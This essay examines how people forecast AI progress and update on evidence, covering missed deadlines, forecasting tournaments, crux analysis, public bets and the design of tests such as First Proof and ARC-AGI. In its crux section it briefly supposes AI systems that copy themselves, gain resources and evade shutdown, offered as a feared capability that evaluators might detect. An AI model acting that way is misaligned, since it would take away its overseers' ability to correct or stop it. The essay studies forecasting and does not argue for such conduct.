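### When is a failure only a delay?

The claim "AI will eventually do this" has no deadline, so no missed date can refute it. It may also be true. Simon's prediction that a machine would become chess champion was 30 years early, but one eventually did. A missed date should still lower the enthusiast's confidence, by an amount that depends on how sure they were.

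Suppose an enthusiast is 90% sure that AI will eventually do some job, and thinks that if it ever does, there is an 80% chance it will happen within five years. If five years pass without it, their confidence that it will ever happen should fall to 64%. If they set a second deadline with the same 80% confidence and miss it too, it should fall to 26%, and after a third to 7%. If they had originally put that chance at 20% instead of 80%, missing the first deadline should have lowered their confidence only from 90% to 88%. A missed deadline should therefore lower an enthusiast's confidence much more if they had said AI would meet it "for sure" or that this was "completely obvious" than if they had said it "may."

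New evidence can restore some of the lost confidence. Waymo's taxis show that driverless cars are possible, regardless of Tesla's record. But an enthusiast has to point to such evidence, because the missed deadline always counts against the claim.

A forecaster can show that a prediction is merely late by saying what should happen in the meantime. If Hinton was right about the direction, AI should do better each year in blind comparisons with radiologists, and hospitals should let it read more scans on its own. If both trends stalled for several years, he could no longer reasonably say that only his timing was wrong. The forecaster also has to judge the prediction by its original claim, so that better image analysis doesn't count as replacing radiologists and a few cars in one city don't count as a million.

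## Bets, agreed tests and public changes of mind

A missed deadline rarely settles an argument about AI, because the two sides haven't agreed beforehand on what it would mean. Some people have tried to do better by debating for months, looking together for questions whose answers would change their minds, or betting on the outcome.

### Argument alone

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts underestimated AI's test scores, was also meant to produce agreement. From June to October, participants debated threats to humanity in online teams, and the organizers offered bonuses for persuasive written arguments. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction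 by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Some participants blamed the format. They knew their teammates mostly as anonymous usernames, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. Another suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. If these problems were the main obstacle, people should have converged more when they could talk properly.

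The institute tested this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The team recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. It also recruited 11 AI safety researchers and other specialists whom it expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%.

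For eight weeks the two camps read, wrote and argued. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. By the end, each camp could state the other's best arguments well.

The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the reaction of politicians and the public to GPT-4, which had just come out.

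One skeptic changed a forecast through reasoning alone. On a call, this participant guessed there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low." The participant decided to multiply it by ten, though the new figure was still tiny. Carlsmith found the same inconsistency between current and expected future forecasts in his own estimates.

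Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how much the stalemate proves. The institute had picked the skeptics for their low forecasts, so failing to persuade them is weaker evidence against an argument than failing to persuade randomly chosen superforecasters. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had not been picked for low forecasts, and they hadn't changed their forecasts much either.

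The two camps hardly disagreed about capability. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. A milestone can therefore convince both camps that AI is more capable than they thought without reducing this disagreement.

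### What a crux is worth

Since arguing didn't bring the camps together, the more useful part of the project was a search for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on a larger dispute. The organizers wanted cruxes that would be settled by 2030. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. They also considered questions from *Conditional Trees*, a related study for which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Participants gave ten-minute forecasts on 33 of the most promising questions and spent about an hour on each of four.

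For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes and the probability they would then give to catastrophe. A good crux needs a reasonable chance of either answer and a large effect on the person's view. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%.

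The value of the question to Alice is the average distance between her new and old beliefs:

*value = 0.35 × D(28%, 20%) + 0.65 × D(15.7%, 20%)*

*D(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))*

With base-10 logarithms, the two distances are about 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the question is worth about 0.0045. If an infallible oracle told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen, that would be worth 0.217. The question is worth about 2% of that, which was enough to put it among the concerned group's better cruxes.

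The 2% figure may understate how much the question would change Alice's mind. Her estimate would move by 5.6 percentage points on average, compared with 32 if she consulted the oracle, so by this simpler measure the question is worth about 17% as much as the oracle. The researchers used logarithms because many skeptics had tiny probabilities, where doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% is a real change of mind. Both measures are reasonable.

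The researchers used a similar calculation to estimate how much each answer would narrow or widen the gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant. They did this for all 121 possible pairs and took the median.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Chance of a yes, concerned | Chance of a yes, skeptics | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.35% smaller |
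| A robot can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.81% smaller |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.11% smaller |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 1.64% larger |
| The US is carrying out at least 4 of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% | 7.10% larger |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 10.33% larger |

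The best crux for bringing people together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. In the median pair, the skeptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. A yes would widen this gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, because the concerned participant would become much more worried while the skeptic's estimate would hardly change. A no would narrow it to about 19. Given the pair's combined 22% chance of a yes, the expected gap is 21.7 points, only one point less than before.

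If this question narrows the gap, it will probably be because the feared abilities fail to appear and the concerned group becomes less worried. The median skeptic said they would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if the abilities appeared, but saw only a 1% chance of that happening.

For each camp, the most informative question was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The skeptics would learn most from whether superforecasters as a group came to put the risk at 5% or more, and the concerned group from whether the named safety researchers halved their estimates. Following people whose judgment you trust can be sensible, since they may have learned something. But it is a bad way to settle a dispute, because the median skeptic would ignore the safety researchers completely.

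The mathematics question asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, a Millennium problem, or one of the problems David Hilbert posed in 1900. As of December 2026, the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both seem to qualify. In 2023 the median skeptic expected a yes to make almost no difference to the risk of catastrophe, and the concerned group's median forecast of that risk was slightly lower after a yes than after a no. These were ten-minute guesses, and either camp may regret them. But a participant who says today that the proofs are little evidence about the risk is repeating a 2023 forecast rather than changing the standard after the fact.

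Rosenberg and colleagues think better questions may exist, but someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is much chance of becoming far more worried, whatever the question. If two people already agreed that some event in the next few years would settle the matter, they would usually disagree about how likely the event was, and could argue about that instead.

### Rivals who expected the same few years

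In July 2025, members of two groups with very different views of AI spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, could not find any. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, from one group, had helped write the *AI 2027* scenario. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, from the other, had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did.

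Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists what the two sides agreed on. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also thought that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody yet knew how to make it reliably share human values, and that governments should watch for any company secretly using AI to improve AI very fast.

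Rising test scores did little to settle Narayanan and Kapoor's argument with the *AI 2027* group because both sides expected them. When both sides expect a result, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and neither has much reason to change its mind. They also disagree about what the tests show. Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe high scores show that AI can do the corresponding job, while the *AI 2027* group thinks some tests are good evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Another disagreement is over how quickly people will adopt very advanced AI, which is the first of six points that AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, warns that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

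Rivals can agree on a prediction and still be wrong. The statement predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, that was wrong within about a year, since OpenAI got most of its October 2026 results from a single prompt each. The authors also agreed that AI able to do virtually everything a person can would probably not arrive before 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo's November 2026 forecasts make it doubtful that they still agree on this.

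The statement contains the beginnings of a crux. It quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as acknowledging that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. METR has since estimated a speed-up at Anthropic, but the statement doesn't specify how large a speed-up would count.

### Litt's bet

A bet forces people to be more precise. In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who often pushed back against hype, was mocking AI predictions on social media. Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, offered him a bet.

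*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms of a bet between Besiroglu and Litt. By March 2030, AI would have to be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without detailed guidance and with no more than $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt, who would also be the judge, put up $750 against Besiroglu's $250, which are fair odds for someone 75% sure of winning.

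That July, after AI had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The proof came 16 months later, but Litt had also written that some or all of the obstacles might be solved soon, or might already have been solved.

Litt then changed his mind in stages. When AI systems solved about half of the ten unpublished problems in First Proof, he said they had done better than he expected, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. In a February 2026 statement, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he wrote that he now expected to lose the bet. He added that he had misjudged even the models that already existed, and that the error had shown more in the tone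 of his comments than in their content. He conceded the bet in August, three and a half years early, days after OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems.

Nothing had yet met the terms of the bet, but the professor said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, "I expect it will happen very soon." He said he had been wrong partly because AI had acquired the abilities it lacked more easily than he expected. Some of those abilities had also turned out to be unnecessary, because a system that is superhuman in some ways can make up for missing human skills.

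Litt had also assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now called "definitely not true". Hofstadter had made a similar assumption about chess. But Litt revised his opinions of the test and of AI together, and said publicly that he had underestimated AI.

The two most famous results of that autumn would probably not have won Besiroglu the bet. The Navier–Stokes proof is not number theory, and its computing cost was about 150 times the limit. The Riemann proof is number theory, but Claude had the help of an outstanding mathematician and nobody has written it up as a paper. Litt would have had good technical grounds for holding out if he had wanted to.

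### Other bets

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, was proud of his record of winning public bets. In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT got a D on his labor economics midterm, he bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that no AI would be able to get an A on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm that March. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had raised false alarms for decades, but that GPT-4 was the real thing.

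One A doesn't settle a bet about five A's, but other people drew the same conclusion. In February 2025, a market listed on the Manifold page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put Caplan's chance of winning at 7%.

That page is mainly about an older bet, from 2022, in which Barnett and Besiroglu wagered that AI would not reach a set of milestones quickly. Barnett conceded the following year, long before the deadline, saying that even if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. One of the pair explained on Manifold that they hadn't thought carefully about the milestones, and hadn't noticed that they would lose if existing trends continued. Both later bet on the other side, against Caplan and Litt.

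Enthusiasts can misjudge bets too. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to combine details correctly within three years. They agreed on five prompts, such as a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, and an AI had to get at least three right, with ten tries at each. Three months later, Alexander published *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen had drawn the pictures, but with robots instead of people, because it wouldn't depict humans. Readers objected that this wasn't what he had bet on, and he withdrew the claim. In July 2025 he wrote *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, after an OpenAI model got all five right.

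Alexander had to keep to his original terms because the prompts were published. He was right about where image generation was heading, and early success with robots was decent evidence for that. But he had counted an easier achievement as the one he had named, which changed the criterion as much as anything the skeptics of computer chess did.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, made a broader bet in December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering a new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and turning any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. The loser gives money to charity, $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage. Those odds are fair if Brundage has about a 91% chance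 of winning.

The bet is still open, and the mathematics of 2026 has surely helped Brundage. But three of the ten tasks call for Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries, and Marcus wins if AI falls short on just those three. A panel of judges will decide, and people who agree about everything AI has done could still disagree about whether a novel is good enough to win a Pulitzer. Besiroglu's terms also relied on judgment, but the skeptic was the judge, so nobody could say that an enthusiast had graded generously.

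### People who changed their minds in public

Most people who change their minds haven't bet anything. Douglas Hofstadter gave up his claim about chess in 1996 but kept his general view of AI. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3's answers to absurd questions were "cluelessly clueless". A year later he told the game designer Amy Jo Kim in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought that machines rivaling the human mind were extremely far off, and he now feared they might soon eclipse humanity.

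He said an accumulation of events had changed his mind: the defeat of Kasparov, the Go programs, improving translation, and finally systems that could answer hard questions in ordinary language. He had publicly discounted at least two of these when they happened, but he seems to have kept track of them anyway, and he revised his forecast late and by a great deal. His taste didn't change, and weeks after the interview he complained in The Atlantic about how badly GPT-4 had written an essay in his voice.

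François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI test, had long argued that language models mostly apply memorized patterns and can't adapt to new problems. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the test in December 2024, he called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and wrote that people would need to update their intuitions about AI. He also said that o3 was not yet generally intelligent, because it still failed some very easy tasks. These statements were consistent, since he had never claimed that passing the test would prove general intelligence.

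Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has revised his AI timelines in both directions. In June 2025, he wrote in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that he had moved them later after spending more than 100 hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. The models could do parts of the work, but they didn't learn from his feedback as a human assistant would. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he moved his timelines much earlier. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

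Patel first changed his mind because of a weakness he had seen for himself. His second change was a response to a success in mathematics, which isn't his field. It required the further assumption that AI research and other kinds of expertise are enough like mathematics for the same methods to work, which Marcus denies.

Others have also become more skeptical. When Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do virtually everything people can was 2028, and the other two had 2031. By the time of the joint statement, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033. They put the change down to events since publication and to improvements in their forecasting model.

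### What tends to move them

Many of these people could check the evidence themselves and didn't need to trust a company's description of its own product. Litt can tell a good number theory paper from a bad one, Caplan graded GPT-4's exam, and Chollet had designed the puzzles. They also knew how hard the task was, unlike many people who read about a milestone in the news.

Personal use is another recurring reason people change their minds, and it can push them either way. Patel's hours with language models made him more skeptical. Kamgarpour, another convert, changed views in October 2026 after using a paid model, which fits Karpathy's suspicion that many people judge AI by its free versions. But people can misjudge AI even when they use it in their own field. METR's programmers wrongly thought it was saving them time. People can probably judge whether an answer is right more accurately than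 how much time AI saved them.

Agreeing on terms in advance makes it harder for people to forget what they expected, but it isn't necessarily what changes their minds. Litt and Barnett conceded before anyone could have made them pay, because other evidence had already convinced them. Another person who lost a bet on the pace of AI came to think that very short timelines were more likely than not, but wrote that the measure they had bet on wasn't the main reason. In these cases, the bet mostly gave people an occasion to say they had been wrong.

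### Who announces a change of mind

People who announce a change of mind are not a random sample of those who follow AI, or even of those who changed their minds. Someone whose view hasn't changed has nothing to announce. Bettors are unusual because they were willing to risk money and embarrassment on a precise claim. Reporters also find a converted skeptic more interesting than someone who has quietly moved a forecast from 2035 to 2038.

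Suppose that in a given year 100 commentators come to expect much more of AI and 80 come to expect much less. If half of the first group say so publicly but only a tenth of the second group do, readers will see 50 people raising their expectations and 8 lowering them. They will think opinion is moving overwhelmingly in one direction when the changes are nearly balanced.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel avoids this problem because it records every participant's answer, whether or not they want to publicize it. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, only somewhat more participants sharply raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society than sharply lowered them. Anyone following only the famous reversals of those months would hardly have guessed that the numbers were so close. These forecasts came before the biggest mathematical results, so the balance may have shifted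 since.

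## How to design an evaluation that persuades people who disagree

Litt could judge a number theory paper for himself, but most people who argue about AI have to rely on somebody else's test. In a well-designed test, each possible result is so much more likely under one side's view than the other's that both sides would update on it.

Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system can prove new theorems, and that a system with this ability would pass a certain test 90% of the time. The skeptic also suspects that the questions leaked, and so thinks a system without the ability would pass 60% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the skeptic's estimate only to 14%. Using unpublished problems might cut the 60% to 5%. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 18 and raise the estimate to 67%.

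An enthusiast might be 90% sure the system has the ability, but think a capable system would fail the test half the time because the testers might give it too little time or the wrong tools. A system without the ability would fail 95% of the time. A failure should then lower the enthusiast's confidence only to 83%. If the testers draw out the system's full ability, so that a capable system would fail only 10% of the time, a failure should lower the enthusiast's confidence to 49%.

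| Test | Skeptic after a pass | Enthusiast after a pass | Skeptic after a failure | Enthusiast after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions may have leaked | 14% | 93% | 3% | 69% |
| Held-out problems, poor setup | 53% | 99% | 6% | 83% |
| Held-out problems, good setup | 67% | 99% | 1% | 49% |

The two people start 80 percentage points apart. A pass on the leaky test leaves them 79 points apart, but any result on the best test brings them within 50 points of each other.

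These probabilities are the audience's estimates, so keeping the problems secret helps designers only if the skeptic believes the problems stayed secret. If the skeptic still thinks there is a 20% chance that the held-out problems leaked, a pass raises their estimate to 38% instead of 67%.

### First Proof's open round

Eleven mathematicians designed *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) to rule out leaked answers. In February 2026, they published ten problems from their own research. They had proved each one in about five pages or less but had never made the proof public. They posted encrypted answers, gave everyone about a week to try the problems, and then released the solutions. None of the mathematicians worked for an AI company, and they took no funding for the project.

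Even so, some material had leaked. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that a nearly identical proof of the ninth problem already existed, and that an archived copy of one author's website contained a sketch of a proof of the first. In the organizers' own trials, public models solved only the ninth and tenth problems, so one of their two successes was suspect, though they failed to solve the first problem despite the sketch.

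AI companies did much better with their own systems. OpenAI first thought that six of its ten proofs were probably right, then withdrew one. Google's system seemed to solve six problems, though experts disagreed about one of them. According to Scientific American, the two companies together solved about eight problems, while everyone using public models solved three.

But the companies had run the systems themselves. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, they chose the best of several attempts. Google said its system had worked without human intervention, but nobody outside the company could check this.

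Howlett writes that the rules disallowed mathematical input from humans, and the introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls such input "strictly against the rules". The organizers later said they hadn't enforced any rules in that round. Either way, the help makes the result harder to interpret. Asking a model for a clearer explanation contributes little to the solution, but telling it which strategy to retry may contribute a lot, since finding the right approach is often the hardest part. Without full transcripts, a skeptic and an enthusiast could each assume whichever kind of help suited their view.

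### Rounds run by the organizers

For the June round, the organizers ran every system themselves, under rules set out in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Every entry had to use publicly available models and had 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. Most entries were harnesses, software that calls AI models many times and checks their work. Thirty experts refereed the anonymous solutions, two or three to each, and a solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* notes that OpenAI was the only company to accept these terms.

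The mathematicians who contributed problems also wrote down in advance how hard and how original they thought the solutions were. Richard Schwartz adapted his problem from a theorem about paper Möbius bands that had taken him about four years, on and off, to prove. He wrote that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, and that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof, which two of them didn't cite. Because Schwartz had already said how he would judge such a solution, nobody could reasonably present it as a brilliant new idea or as a simple lookup.

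| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organizers | Organizers |
| Who judged the proofs | Informal online discussion | 30 referees | 30 referees |
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Solved by OpenAI's model | 5, with some human help | 5 | 7 |
| Solved by the best system | 6, one disputed | 7 | 9 |
| Solved by at least one system | About 8 | 7 | 10 |

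A few of the June verdicts were close calls, and Scientific American credits the best system with solving six or seven problems. First Proof (2026) announced that the best system in October was again ProofCouncil, an academic harness that consults several companies' models. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run on the ten problems, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $36 and solved only two fewer.

The October round also penalized wrong answers to discourage systems from answering with unwarranted confidence. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with zero for declining to answer. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, a system should answer only when its proof has more than a 50% chance of being correct. Siege, an entry from Anthropic, declined five problems and solved three of the other five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*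 (2026).

Enthusiasts who worry about bad setups can find support in these results. In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), three entries relied on GPT-6 Astra. The model solved seven problems on its own, nine inside the ProofCouncil harness, and only four inside another harness, MerLean. Anyone who had seen only MerLean's score would have badly underestimated the model. In June, timeouts had corrupted Princeton's entry, and ProofCouncil had lost one problem to a technical fault.

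Solving two more problems in October than in June is weak evidence of progress by itself. A system that could solve 60% of such problems in both rounds would gain two or more by luck about a quarter of the time. But the October problems could have longer proofs, so the improvement may be larger than it looks.

### Whose views moved

Before the first round, Litt expected public models to produce two or three clearly correct solutions. That was about right, but the companies' systems surprised him. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at Sorbonne University in France, told Howlett that colleagues were "in shock". But Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who had used AI to solve an Erdős problem, was somewhat disappointed. A good test should be able to raise some people's estimates and lower others' in this way, though two or three quotations can't show how many people changed their estimates.

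In Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs* (2026), Howlett says that some mathematicians decided after the first round of First Proof that AI was advancing faster than they had thought. Many others maintained that AI could never turn its curiosity in new directions as humans do. First Proof gave them no reason to reconsider, because humans choose its questions. Its organizers say they don't yet know how to test whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

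By September, *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) took as a premise that AI would soon be "robustly superhuman" at most or all of mathematics. First Proof explains little of this view, since Litt points to several major open problems that AI had solved by then.

Nobody seems to have asked the same mathematicians for their estimates before and after a round. The organizers plan another round for January 2027, so someone could ask a few dozen doubters now how likely they think it is that AI can do research mathematics, and how their estimates would change after a score of 3, 6 or 9. Asking them again after the round would show whether they updated as they had predicted.

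### ARC-AGI: better tests or moving goalposts?

First Proof replaces its problems every round but keeps testing the same thing, while ARC-AGI has changed what it tests. François Chollet designed the first version, from 2019, to measure how efficiently a system picks up a new skill. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

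The second version, from 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder to find, for example by combining several. The third, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. This version was meant to measure exploration and planning as well as reasoning about a fixed puzzle.

AI systems took about five years to do well on the first version. On the second, Chollet and colleagues reported 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% a year and a half later, in November 2026. On the third, the best models scored under 1% in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Mowshowitz reports 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

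A score near zero at launch is weaker evidence of AI's limits than it seems, because Chollet and colleagues look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. It shows that such tasks still exist, but not how common they are. For the same reason, the rise from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months doesn't mean that AI's intelligence grew in proportion.

The second version refined the test. People could still solve the puzzles, but a model from the family that had done well on the first version scored 3%, so the first version had evidently missed a weakness. Chollet wasn't moving the goalposts, since he had also granted that o3's earlier result was an important advance.

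Readers can still shift the standard by citing only the latest version of a test and forgetting the ones AI has already passed. They will then always have a test that AI fails. The weaknesses have also been disappearing faster, in roughly five years, then 18 months, then eight months. A skeptic who thinks the next version will expose a deep limit of current AI should say how long they expect that limit to last.

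People can also disagree about the test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a version of the test adapted for OpenAI's models. An enthusiast may say the adaptation drew out the model's full ability, while a skeptic may suspect that it accounts for part of the score. Publishing scores for both the original and adapted versions is the right response, but the two sides should also agree before the test which score will settle their argument.

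### Testing AI on paid work

Someone can accept every ARC-AGI score and still doubt that AI is good for much outside tests, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, addresses that doubt more directly. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, then measures how often judges find the AI's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

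This test includes a human comparison, and its tasks obviously matter to somebody, but it is worse than ARC-AGI at showing why a system failed. An agent may lack taste, misread the client's instructions or produce a file that won't open, and all three count the same. The test also gives no credit for work that is almost good enough, so AI could improve from hopeless to nearly acceptable on every project without changing its score. A little more progress might then raise the score very quickly.

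The judges have to decide what counts as equally good, and in translation evaluations, more careful judges sometimes reversed the result. Freelance projects also leave out much of what employees do, because somebody has already decided what needs doing and written it down. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs, or even 41.3% of freelance work unless the projects are typical of it. But a skeptic who said in 2025 that AI would stay useless for real projects can't dismiss this score as skill at puzzles.

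### What a percentage means

GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of the problems in First Proof's October round. It scored 3% in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, where the other four AI systems scored 0%. Both tests use research mathematics, so people who disagree about AI can each quote an accurate figure to support their view.

Most of the difference comes from the problems. Every First Proof problem has a human proof of limited length. Adamczewski and Bloom used 68 unsolved Erdős problems, which Bloom picked from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Each AI system could spend $300 per problem and had to write its answer in Lean so that a computer could check it. Astra settled two of them, a score of 3%. That would be a poor exam score, but a year earlier most mathematicians would have been astonished to see an AI system settle two open problems for a few hundred dollars each.

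First Proof's scores also depend on how the organizers select problems. Before the June round, they tried candidates on several public models and threw out one that a model quickly reduced to a known result. The models solved none of the ten that remained. This selection makes the test better at detecting progress beyond those models, but it also means a score of seven out of ten doesn't estimate the share of ordinary research problems AI can solve.

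*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on a random sample of conjectures that mathematicians have published, so nobody can choose the problems that suit their case. The sample still covers only questions that mathematicians thought worth writing down as conjectures, and leaves out the many small steps that take up most of their time.

A precise claim would prevent some of these misunderstandings. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a template: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Two people arguing about whether AI "can do mathematics" may have filled in each "some" differently. If so, no test will settle their argument until they compare their versions of the claim.

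### When the rules hide a forecast

Fine print can cause the same confusion in forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that Dan Mayland answered the panel's question about AI solving a Millennium problem with a 2% chance by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

His first number was low because of how he read the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. It doesn't show that he expected little of AI. He took "solved" to mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had accepted the solution. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025, so he could almost rule that out, however good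 AI became.

His other forecasts should be read the same way. To count by the end of 2030, a solution would have to be out by the end of 2028. His 40% forecast for 2030 therefore implied at least a 40% chance of a solution by the end of 2028, even though his 2027 forecast looked deeply skeptical. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20% for 2030. Mayland thought that the institute's rules might have lowered their forecasts, but nobody can tell how much without asking them.

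OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, so under the two-year rule the institute can't accept it before the autumn of 2028. If the question follows that rule, the answer for 2027 will be no. Forecasters often score themselves by squaring the gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, so lower is better. Mayland's 2% would score 0.0004. Someone who gave 90% because they correctly expected AI to solve such a problem in time would score 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1.

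The rules were clear, and forecasters should read them carefully, but a forecast made under them was as much about the institute's procedures as about AI. The panel could have asked separately when AI would produce a proof that experts accept and when the institute would recognize it. Even a one-line explanation beside each probability would have shown which question the forecaster was answering.

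### Matching the design to the doubt

Skeptics who expect an AI to pass by a shortcut should help write the test, so that the designers can block that shortcut in advance. In return, the skeptics should agree not to allege a new one afterwards without evidence. Enthusiasts should also be able to object to the time limit, tools and budget before the test. First Proof partly follows this approach, since its problems come from mathematicians independent of the AI companies, while developers supply their own harnesses.

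Both sides should also say what each result will mean. Schwartz did this in words, but probabilities would be better, because words like "impressed" can be reinterpreted after the result. Two other contributors to the June round, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, estimated that an advanced system had a 40–50% chance of completing the hardest step of their problem, but they didn't record what they would conclude if it did. A designer needs to know how likely each side currently thinks it is that the system has the ability, and how likely each side thinks the system would be to pass with the ability and without it.

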